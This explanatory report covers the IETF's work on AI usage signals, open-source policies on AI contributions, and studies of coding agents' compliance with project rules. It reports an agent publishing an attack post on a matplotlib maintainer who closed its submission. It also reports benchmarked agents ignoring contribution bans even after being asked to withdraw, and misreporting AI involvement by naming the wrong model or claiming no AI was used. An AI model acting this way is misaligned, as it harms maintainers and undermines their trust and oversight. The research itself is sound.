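The charter gave the group until the end of August 2025 to finish both documents. In September the chairs held a last call to confirm that a draft was ready for the IETF's leadership to review, but the last call failed. On 23 September the IETF moved both deadlines to August 2026.

By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the disputed terms and were working towards a "minimum viable product".

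Participants at the April meeting also argued about when a company or institution might properly ignore a preference. Some wanted the draft to list reasons such as academic research and accessibility, so that cautious libraries and universities would know the usual exceptions still applied. Others replied that the IETF had no mandate to set such policy. The August draft contains no list, so the most cautious institutions will probably forgo the most uses that the exceptions allow.

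Under the August draft, anyone who receives a preference may choose whether to follow it. A warning near the top says the draft's contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", and the group missed its second deadline too. In early November, Cooper reported that members had mostly settled on a definition of search and were close to agreement on training, but were still arguing about AI answers. Rough consensus depends on answering each technical objection, but the argument over AI answers is largely about who should profit from a publisher's work.

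### Signals that few crawlers read

Others had already published signals without waiting for the IETF. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, introduced a "noai" tag in 2022 for pages whose owners refuse AI training. img2dataset, a popular program for downloading images in bulk, skips files that a server sends with the tag unless the user turns the check off. In 2023 the company Spawning launched ai.txt, a file similar to robots.txt for images and other media. In *AI.TXT*, Cardillo (2026) proposed a file with the same name that would also cover licensing and attribution.

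The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt in 2024 as a file that directs AI tools to a site's most useful pages. It does not restrict their access. SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-marketing software, found the file on about 10 percent of nearly 300,000 domains in 2025, but found no sign that chatbots cited those domains more often.

AIPREF's Content-Usage line has made even less headway. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a tracker from a company that tests websites, listed no deployments in August 2026 beyond the authors' demonstrations. Rules that name particular AI crawlers are much more common. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports them on 13 percent of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026. The large AI companies have promised to obey those rules, which is probably one reason site owners write them.

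### The October draft

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, sent AIPREF a much narrower proposal. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts the name of a use where a crawler's name would normally go:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
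Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

By adding these lines, the recipe owner would refuse AI training on everything except her press kit, where she would invite it. AIPREF's vocabulary defines "AI training."

Kelley's format is easier for companies to adopt than the Content-Usage line. Google's software discards any robots.txt line it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*), but existing software reads Kelley's group as rules for one more crawler.

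The group doesn't stop any crawler from fetching a page. Kessler (2026) points out in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that a ban under the asterisk doesn't count as a training preference either. So under Kelley's draft, a site that has banned every crawler for years has stated no preference about training.

Because the preference covers only use, an owner can't tell from her server's log whether a company respected it. Google-Extended has the same weakness. In the compliance condition, p is therefore lower than for a ban on a named crawler. A court or the EU's AI Office could demand the company's internal records, but the owner of a recipe site can't.

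The draft also doesn't cover AI answers. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, called the proposal "window dressing". He objected that the companies had not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl's archive. He still thought the signal had some value as one more control.

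Abu-Fadel also cites data from the firm ScalePost, which tracked about 1 billion requests that the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publisher properties over 30 days. Only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt, but that isn't evidence that the companies ignore the file in general. It is still 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property on average, and the standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for a day. The average could still hide a fetcher that never reads the file, and ChatGPT-User didn't read it in Chen and colleagues' test.

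### When the companies will honour it, and which setting wins

None of the companies had the signal working when they announced their support. Rijo (2026) compares their timetables in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | If the signal conflicts with the company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | A training preference on a single page overrides robots.txt |
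| Google | Early 2027 | An explicit Google-Extended rule wins |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | No order stated |
| Anthropic | Has started work, no date | No order stated |
| Meta | No commitment | – |

Google applies the shared opt-out to more than training. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that it will treat the opt-out as a ban on Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that label. Google-Extended also controls grounding in the Gemini app, which means giving the model web pages to work from while it answers.

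The recipe owner might be pleased that refusing training would also remove her recipes from the Gemini app's answers. A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite it can allow Google-Extended, but Google may then train on its articles too. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding.

Microsoft has separate controls for AI training and AI search grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a further option that lets Microsoft's own products draw on a page while keeping it out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other companies.

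These settings replace two older tags, NoCache and NoArchive. Since 2023, owners have been able to use those tags to limit what Bing's chatbot does with a page, according to Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*. The tags stop working as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Sasson warns that Microsoft will disregard them across a whole site as soon as it detects one of the new preferences there. If an owner with 10,000 tagged pages updates ten of them early, the other 9,990 lose their protection, because grounding is allowed by default.

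OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It hasn't explained which instruction it will follow if a site refuses training through the shared signal but allows GPTBot by name. AIPREF's August draft would apply the more restrictive instruction, but OpenAI hasn't promised to follow that draft.

### Why the companies accepted it

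The companies may have accepted the rule because one of them wrote it and it restricts them little. All four had already promised to follow robots.txt when crawling for training data by signing the EU's code of practice. When a site that bans GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended adds the shared group, it denies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost no further access.

By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the real burden on AI companies depends on how many sites will refuse training for the first time because it is now easier. Those sites would come mostly from the 87 percent of the September sample with no rules for AI crawlers. Their number may stay small, since many owners never touch robots.txt, but it could rise quickly if a large hosting company added the group to its customers' files by default. Advertisers objected when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default, and AI companies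 haven't yet faced a similar change.

Google instead says that training is the part of the vocabulary that is ready, while discussions on the rest continue. The history of the group's own drafts supports this, since AIPREF went from five categories to two and still couldn't finish. But the explanation fits Kelley's draft less well because, as Cooper points out, that draft has no equivalent for search, although the group had mostly agreed on a definition and the companies that run nearly all web search were backing the proposal.

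A search signal would have committed Google and Microsoft to a definition of search that excludes AI summaries, though site owners could not have refused AI answers with that signal alone. The companies may have thought the signal unnecessary, because owners can already allow or block search crawlers by name.

The October draft also didn't come from consensus. Kelley submitted it as an individual, and the companies announced their support before the working group had discussed it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to Abu-Fadel. The companies can answer that the IETF has always valued running code, and Google has said it will keep refining the proposal in the group. The slow search for consensus explains which definitions were available in October, but how little the companies give up better explains why they chose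 training and left out search. If AIPREF agrees on a category for AI answers and the same four companies decline to adopt it, that explanation will be much stronger.

So far, companies have offered controls over AI answers only outside the IETF. Microsoft volunteered its grounding setting, though it warns that sites refusing grounding may be less visible in AI products. Google announced a control for its AI search features in June 2026, and Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentions discussions with Britain's competition regulator. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that the first version works only for a whole site and that the regulator gave Google until 3 March 2027 to let owners choose page by page. Google's control lets the recipe owner refuse its AI summaries and stay in its ordinary search results.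 AIPREF has not yet agreed on a category for that choice.

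## What rules have open-source projects written for AI contributions?

A website owner cannot see what a company does with a page after fetching it. Open-source maintainers have more control, because nothing enters their code until one of them merges it. But a maintainer has to read a submission before refusing it, and AI has made submissions far easier to write but not much easier to read.

### Why cheap contributions cause trouble

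In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) treat code review as an investment of scarce time. Until recently, even a weak patch (a proposed code change) took hours to write, so maintainers could take that effort as a sign that the patch deserved a reading and that a newcomer might be worth teaching. A contributor can now use AI to generate the patch, its description, the tests and the replies to reviewers within minutes, so a polished submission is weak evidence of either.

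Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for reviews, each review takes an hour, and the project receives four patches a week. She can read them all. If AI raises the number to forty, she can read only five, and she has lost the signs that would have helped her choose them.

The Zig programming language project bans AI contributions, and its main concern is newcomers. The team reviews a newcomer's first patch partly in the hope of gaining a regular contributor, but review comments do little to train someone who submits code written by a model.

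### False security reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and most online services. From April 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs such "bug bounties". The programme paid out more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

The quality of reports then fell sharply. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that more than 15 percent of reports had described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5 percent did from 2025. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine an AI-written report of a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and left HackerOne. It continued to ban and publicly ridicule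 people who sent "AI slop" (careless AI-generated material).

Within weeks the false reports had almost stopped. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying rewards, and 15 to 16 percent of reports again described real vulnerabilities by April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

The evidence that ending the bounty caused the improvement is weak. HackerOne's figures showed no similar flood at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, so money alone did not cause curl's problem. When asked about the sudden improvement, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, said that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told him they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but better AI tools would explain a change across so many projects, unlike a decision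 at curl.

Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. Stenberg says the rate of reports roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026, so if curl received 100 in part of 2025, it would have received about 200 in an equally long part of 2026. At a vulnerability rate of 5 percent, the first batch would contain five vulnerabilities and 95 other reports. At 15 percent, the second would contain 30 vulnerabilities and 170 others, many of them ordinary bugs that also needed fixing. Assessing a report takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, and better reports take longer.

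In one week of October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly update, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, where more people could help. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice he often gets to ignore AI-written reports. He says that most of them are accurate and that ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users exposed to it.

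### An agent's dispute with matplotlib

On 9 February 2026 an AI agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents. Manita and Amari found no sign that a person had vouched for the change. Matplotlib already banned contributions from autonomous agents, and maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission on 11 February.

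The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", calling Shambaugh insecure and accusing him of protecting a "little fiefdom". Matplotlib's rule kept the code out but did not protect Shambaugh from the post, and the project had no further penalty that would affect a program with no career or reputation to lose.

The same account had also submitted a change to SymPy, a mathematics program. SymPy's policy covered people who use AI tools, on the assumption that a person would answer for each submission. A participant on its mailing list pointed out that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February. By 7 May the project had closed the proposal without adopting it.

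### What the policies say

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found policies on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that were still active in 2026 and had at least 100 recorded changes. They searched the projects' contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" (large language model), read the matches by hand and added any separate AI policy files.

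Of those 118 policies, 51 percent welcomed AI help, 27 percent permitted it and 22 percent discouraged it. Hora and Robbes also report that 51 percent required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74 percent required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews the work and takes responsibility for it.

Some of these categories are broader than their names suggest. Hora and Robbes give Electron, a tool for building desktop programs, as an example of required disclosure, but Electron only encourages it. Their "discouraged" group includes projects that ban AI help outright, but also the social network Mastodon, which does "not encourage" it. Many policies are also vague. Several ask for disclosure when AI did a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, and a contributor can easily decide that it did not.

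Robles and German added a list of 106 policies that volunteers had compiled, which brought the total to 209 projects after they removed duplicates. That list contains many more bans, so the combined set cannot show how common any rule is. They used it instead to study why projects chose their rules. An AI model made a first pass through the policies, and they then checked every case by hand.

| Reason given | 42 projects that ban AI contributions | 34 projects that set conditions |
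|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 81% | 88% |
| Code quality | 79% | 100% |
| Contributor must understand the code | – | 100% |
| Copyright and licensing | 57% | 26% |
| Community and human conversation | 36% | 41% |
| Newcomers' learning | 33% | 35% |
| Ethics (labour, consent, environment) | 19% | – |

A dash means that the reason is not in the list for that group. The remaining projects, which mostly allow AI, rarely explained why.

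Projects that ban AI-written code and projects that allow it share most of their concerns. They mainly disagree about whether the code is acceptable if the contributor understands it. Copyright is a much more common concern among the projects that ban it, and a contributor who can explain every line may still not know whether the model copied some of them.

Seven projects, including NumPy and matplotlib, accept code written with AI if the contributor discloses it, but refuse AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain that maintainers can test code, whereas a report of an imaginary bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce the bug. Curl had this problem in 2025.

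Only 17 of the 209 projects treat newcomers and regulars differently. Five let trusted maintainers use AI as they see fit. Six, including Firefox and the compiler project LLVM, reserve easy tasks labelled "good first issue" for people who want to learn. LLVM also expects contributors to answer reviewers' questions about their own work.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Every patch to the Linux kernel must include a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence. The kernel's developers introduced the certificate in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed to own parts of Linux.

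The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents "MUST NOT" add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's help.

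The Linux kernel's policy began with a 2025 proposal by the developer Sasha Levin to add configuration files for coding assistants to the kernel. According to LWN, Vlastimil Babka called this premature because the project had no rules yet for the people using those assistants. At their annual summit that December, kernel maintainers agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

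Torvalds merged the policy on 10 February 2026, and it appeared in Linux 7.0. The patch *docs* (Levin, 2025) also added a notice to the kernel's README that instructs any AI coding assistant to read the policy before contributing.

The original "Assisted-by" line named the tool and the model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". On 1 July Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed replacing these details with "LLM". Brauner complained that the kernel's permanent record had become free advertising for AI companies, and favoured dropping disclosure. The next day another maintainer, Jeff Layton, posted a patch to delete the requirement. Layton argued that many people tried to follow it but not everyone did, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

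On the Linux kernel mailing list, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for the rule. Developers could find the code a model had touched if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet could not guess whether this would ever prove useful, and thought the project should enforce the rule or drop it.

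Corbet also counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. Nobody knows how many changes should have been tagged. If AI helped with 20 percent of all changes, three-quarters of those lacked the tag. At least one maintainer was also deleting the tags before accepting patches, so the count probably understates how many people disclosed using AI.

A contributor loses little and gains little by adding the tag, and a reviewer can seldom prove that someone left it out, so the compliance condition predicts patchy results. Corbet offered a kinder explanation on the Linux kernel mailing list, where he said he thought simple ignorance of the rule was one of the biggest reasons people broke it. When he asked documentation contributors about their work, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and add the tag from then on. If he is right, reminders may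 achieve more than penalties, as Chayes and Chayes argued about treaties.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, opposed Layton's patch. He wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that he wanted to know when AI was involved so that he could review patches accordingly, but did not care which model a contributor named. Lorenzo Stoakes added that people can take offence when a reviewer asks whether they used AI, and that the tag makes the conversation easier.

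On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's wording and asked for signs of consensus, because he did not think it was his role to set such policy. Several developers approved it, and the current Linux kernel documentation asks for the short form, "Assisted-by: LLM".

The current document also sets out steps for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must try to build a test that triggers a suspected bug, and must nearly always write a fix and check that it works. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to decide whether to submit the result. These steps return some of the checking to the contributor. In his slides, Stenberg complains that the reports curl receives rarely contain fixes.

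### Projects that ban AI code

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethics. It's FOSS reports that NetBSD, another operating system, treats AI-generated code as "tainted" and accepts it only with written approval from its core developers. OpenJDK, the project behind the Java language, lets contributors use AI privately to understand or debug its code, but not to produce what they submit.

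Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, raises an unusual copyright concern in its policy, that a model may have learned from leaked confidential Apple material. Asahi's developers work out how Apple's hardware behaves without Apple's help, and code taken from such material could put the whole project at legal risk.

A ban on AI-written code is hard to check because a short fix written by a model may look exactly like one written by a person. It therefore binds honest contributors most, as restrictive model licences do. A ban might still help a project in a copyright dispute, since the project could show that it had forbidden the code, but no court seems to have considered this argument.

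Robles and German sorted the 42 bans by main purpose. Eighteen protect quality, 16 respond to legal uncertainty and eight rest on ethical objections. Better models might persuade some of the projects concerned about quality to change their minds, and curl's experience with security reports shows how quickly quality can improve. A clear court ruling could persuade some of those concerned about legal uncertainty. Neither would affect a project like postmarketOS, a phone operating system, which objects to the working conditions and energy use behind AI tools.

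### How maintainers enforce their rules

Maintainers, like committees that enforce codes of conduct, rely mostly on their power to refuse. Projects have found several ways to refuse a contribution before anyone spends time reviewing it.

| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closing submissions | FastAPI refuses low-effort work | Somebody still has to look at it |
| Blocking accounts | Matplotlib also reports agents to GitHub | A new account costs nothing |
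| Approving contributors in advance | pi, a coding agent | Newcomers need an introduction |
| Limiting open submissions | curl allows two per person | Slows productive contributors too |
| Refusing outside code | lazygit and PocketBase | Loses useful fixes |
| Ending rewards | curl's bug bounty | Honest researchers lose them too |

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, turned advance approval into a reusable tool called Vouch in February 2026. Trusted participants keep a file of people they vouch for, and the project can automatically close submissions from anyone else. Because projects can also consult one another's lists, a contributor who behaves badly in one may lose access to others. This restores some of the reputational pressure that ranchers in Shasta County used to discipline their neighbours. Vouch also gives early contributors an advantage over capable newcomers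 who know nobody.

Curl limits every contributor to two open submissions, so it doesn't need to detect AI. Stenberg introduced the limit in October 2026 after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their agents had written. A person who wants to submit 20 generated patches has to see the first ones through review before sending more, so the number of patches no longer depends on how fast a model can write them.

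About 200 automated checks must pass before a person reads a change to curl's code. Stenberg said this was why bad code submissions had troubled curl much less than bad security reports. Smaller projects with few tests cannot filter this way.

Written policies differ in how much they provide for enforcement. Manita and Amari scored six organisations from 0 to 5 on whether their rules were mandatory, covered autonomous agents and included a way to check compliance or punish violations. Matplotlib got a 5 for its ban and its threat to report agents to GitHub, while the Linux Foundation, which leaves enforcement to individual projects, got a 1. But the scores are based on the text of each policy, and the dispute with crabby-rathbun happened at Matplotlib despite its top score.

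Nobody appears to have measured what most of these methods achieve. A useful study would compare similar projects before and after a rule, and count both the good and the bad contributions the rule turned away. Hora and Robbes call for research on this harm to legitimate contributors. For now, the evidence is mainly maintainers' own accounts. Curl's history shows how easily a change in the tools could be mistaken for the effect of a rule.

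### The case against disclosure

Hora and Robbes found four projects that explicitly do not require disclosure of AI use. ClickHouse, a database, calls AI "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE" (the program in which developers write code). Cypress, a tool for testing websites, neither restricts AI nor asks about it. The makers of goose, itself an AI agent, say it would be odd if a contributor had not used an agent.

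These projects reasonably argue that whoever submits code is responsible for it, whichever tools they used, and that reviewers should judge the code itself. A disclosure rule also draws extra suspicion to contributors who admit to using AI but not to those who hide it. Brauner's complaint that most people outside the core developers will not disclose supports this argument. He suggested on the Linux kernel mailing list that each part of the kernel decide for itself.

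Kroah-Hartman replies that the tag already helps him with many patches, even though other patches omit it. Reviewers who know that a model wrote a patch can look for the mistakes models tend to make, which is useful when they have forty patches and time to review only five.

Disclosing AI use becomes less informative as more contributors use AI. Stenberg reported in October that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of security reports that curl had received in recent months. Disclosing this would not have distinguished any of them, and curl's vulnerability policy instead asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words. If AI becomes as common in kernel patches, reviewers will learn almost nothing from "Assisted-by: LLM". Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, has been adding a note of what the model did, such as design, code or tests, which would still be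 informative if everyone used AI.

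## Do coding agents follow the rules that projects write?

A tag such as "Assisted-by: LLM" depends on whoever prepares the patch to add it. That may now be a coding agent that finds the bug, writes the fix and drafts the description. Many projects have therefore started to write rules for agents, and in 2026 researchers began to test whether agents follow them.

### The file that agents load automatically

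AGENTS.md is a plain text file of instructions for coding agents, kept in a project's main folder. Many coding tools load it at the start of a session, so the agent doesn't have to look for it. Anthropic's Claude Code uses its own file, CLAUDE.md, and has also read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub and found one or both files in 26.3 percent of them, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The rules mostly cover code style, how to build the program and how the agent should work. About three-quarters of the instructions come without a reason.

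Projects disagree about whether an agent should disclose its role. Of those with rules on commit messages, the notes attached to each saved change, 7.5 percent forbid crediting an AI and 3.5 percent require it. For pull request descriptions, however, 5.8 percent require disclosure and 1.9 percent forbid it. An agent that handled disclosure the same way everywhere would break some projects' rules, so it has to read each project's own.

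The location of a rule also matters. In an earlier version of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, for example, the maintainers spread the AI rules over three files.

| File | When an agent sees it | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Automatically, at the start | No mostly AI-written submissions; disclose AI use; stop if a user asks for a fix |
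| CONTRIBUTING.md | If it opens the file | Review everything by hand; be able to explain every line; no AI-written descriptions |
| Pull request template | When it drafts the submission | Only a link to CONTRIBUTING.md |

Suppose a contributor asks an agent to fix a bug in llama.cpp. The agent loads the project's *AGENTS.md*, which contains the ban and tells the agent to send the user to the project's guidelines. If it carries on, it reaches *pull_request_template.md*, a single line asking contributors to read those guidelines. The rule against AI-written descriptions is in *CONTRIBUTING.md*, so an agent that does not follow the link will not see the rule and will break it by writing a description.

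The maintainers later put this rule in AGENTS.md as well. The developers of google/benchmark, a tool for timing code, avoided the problem by keeping their AI rules in one place. Their change *Add AGENTS.md* puts a ban on fully autonomous contributions in that file, and CONTRIBUTING.md refers readers to it.

### How Yang, He and Zhou tested four agents

The most direct test of whether coding agents follow such rules is *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, published in July 2026 by Wenhao Yang, Runzhi He and Minghui Zhou of Peking University. They collected 455 rules from 102 communities and kept four types. A refusal rule bans AI contributions, a disclosure rule requires contributors to say they used AI, a verification rule requires certain checks before submission, and a handoff rule reserves a step for a human, such as opening the pull request.

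The researchers then chose 106 bug reports from 49 projects with such rules. They gave each agent a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed, and confirmed that the rule already existed at that point. To make the copy, they imported only the older versions into an empty folder. Downloading the project and switching it back to an older version would have left the fix in the stored history, where one command could reveal it.

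The agent had to fix the bug, save its changes and fill in a pull request description, but nothing went to a real project. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in a standard coding tool, under four conditions:

- **Unaided.** The project's files stayed as they were.
- **Reminder.** One added sentence in AGENTS.md stated that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy.
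- **Quote.** AGENTS.md contained the exact text of the rule.
- **Feedback.** If an unaided run broke the rule, the agent received one message that named the clause and asked it to correct its submission.

A program checked facts such as whether a required test had run. For everything else, an AI judge answered a fixed list of questions and had to cite evidence from the agent's log. Uncertain answers counted as violations. An agent passed a refusal test only if it said it was declining because of the project's policy, so an agent that simply failed to fix the bug got no credit. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution and gave a policy reason in none of them. People later audited a random sample and found no errors in the judge's decisions.

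### What the agents did

The agents rarely looked for rules that weren't loaded automatically. When a rule was in another file, they opened that file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5 percent).

| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
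| Hand off | 0% | – | – | 0–33% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the four agents. The last column includes both runs that complied without feedback and runs that complied after it.

Unaided, GPT-5.5 complied with the verification rule 92 percent of the time, but the rule did not bind it. It ran the checks by default, almost always without having seen the rule, and would probably have done the same in a project without the rule. GPT-5.3-Codex skipped the checks by default, running them 4 percent of the time.

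Quoting the rule in AGENTS.md increased disclosure for three of the four agents, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 37 to 77 percent. It made almost no difference to verification. Sonnet ran the required checks in 42 percent of runs with or without the quoted rule. Verification improved only when the agent received a message, after it had finished, identifying the clause it had broken. GPT-5.3-Codex then ran the checks in all 27 corrected runs.

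Refusal hardly improved under any condition. Even when feedback cited the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its contribution, GPT-5.5 did so in none of 30 cases, GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30, DeepSeek in four of 27 and Sonnet in seven of 30. On handoff, only DeepSeek improved after feedback, in three of nine cases.

Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They suspect that training is the cause, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks and never for deciding not to start. Nobody has tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by training an agent with policy-based refusals counted as successes, then checking whether it also refuses in projects outside its training.

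As with shallow treaties, good compliance with disclosure rules is poor evidence that agents will obey bans, because an agent can obey a ban only by abandoning its task. Disclosure rules are more common, though. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies and found that 48.8 percent required disclosure and 14.9 percent forbade AI in code contributions.

The samples are small, so zero refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6 percent, and zero handoffs in nine runs with a rate of up to 33.6 percent. Yang, He and Zhou also have only weak evidence for their claim that more capable models resist bans more strongly. It rests largely on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in none of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused after reading the quoted rule, which it did three times.

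### Disclosures that name the wrong company

Some agents disclosed that an AI had done the work but named another company's model. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as "Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)". The judge knew which model was running and counted these disclosures as violations. These violations are the main reason GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55 percent on disclosure after feedback. A few agents ticked a box in the template stating that no AI was involved.

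A likely explanation is that models learn from public code what a disclosure looks like and copy the name along with the format. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how some tools add the agent to a commit as a co-author and others leave no mark. The marks in public code therefore come mostly from the first group. Zarzycki checked the latest 100 commits of projects with agent files, and of the projects with any AI-marked commit, 88 percent had at least one marked as Claude's.

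One purpose of the Linux kernel's original tag was to let developers find a particular model's code later. False names would defeat that purpose, because a search for the model would miss code tagged with another model's name. The kernel's newer tag, "Assisted-by: LLM", avoids false names by not naming a model, so developers can't use it to find a particular model's code.

Sjors (2025), in *doc*, proposed adding an AGENTS.md to Bitcoin Core that asks agents to name themselves in commit messages. He reported that agents usually did so, but noted that anyone could edit the message afterwards. The companies that make coding tools could easily have the tool add the model's name itself, since the tool has that information, but this would not stop a person who wants to hide the model's role.

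### Whose instruction should prevail?

In the benchmark's refusal test, a user asked the agent to fix a bug and prepare a pull request, but a file written by somebody else prohibited this. Guidance published with the AGENTS.md format in 2025 gave explicit chat requests priority over the file.

That order has a security reason, since anyone can publish a repository and an agent that obeyed every file it opened would be easy to hijack. In llama.cpp's rewritten AGENTS.md, the maintainers tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to change their memory or configuration so that they no longer consider contributing to the project. The maintainers have a good reason to ask for this, but an attacker's file could contain the same kind of instruction.

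A ban on AI contributions does not stop people from using AI on the code, and llama.cpp exempts private copies from its rules. The project is harmed only when somebody submits the result. Under the earlier version of those rules, an agent whose user insisted on going ahead only had to warn them that reviewers were less likely to accept the work.

An agent could therefore respect both the user and the project by fixing the bug, explaining the ban and letting the user decide whether to submit. In the benchmark, an agent that prepared a pull request with such a warning would still have failed, because only declining counted as a pass. The 0 percent rate of unaided refusal is partly a result of this strict definition.

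The failures in the feedback runs are harder to excuse. The message in the session asked the agent to withdraw, so the latest request agreed with the project's rule. An agent that kept its work at that point was no longer putting its user's request ahead of a stranger's file. The four agents together withdrew in 13 of 117 cases.

### Newer models and real projects

All four models have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have repeated the refusal test on newer ones. The closest later study, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), turned the written rules of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks. It tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 500 bug-fixing tasks, with two coding tools and two ways of supplying the rules, for a total of 8,000 runs.

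In half of the runs, the researchers told the agent where to find the project's rules and asked it to read them before starting. The agent tried to fetch them in only 28.9 percent of those runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6 percent. The models differed greatly; in one tool, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6 percent of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8 percent.

Rules on AI contributions had the lowest compliance of the eight categories, at 15 percent in one tool and 21 percent in the other. Compliance with rules on language and framework style was about 84 percent, probably because models learn common conventions in training. In the remaining runs, the researchers put all of a project's rules in a local file and told the agent to read it. Compliance with the AI rules rose only to 27 and 31 percent, while compliance with rules on commits rose from about 60 percent to nearly 90.

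These figures are much lower than the 60 to 77 percent disclosure rates that three of the agents in the earlier benchmark reached when the rule was quoted. The two studies used different models and scoring, but they also gave agents different amounts to read. Yang, He and Zhou added a single rule to AGENTS.md, whereas the local file in the later study held all of the project's rules, 167 in matplotlib's case. An agent may overlook one rule among so many, so maintainers who care most about a few rules have a reason to keep the file short.

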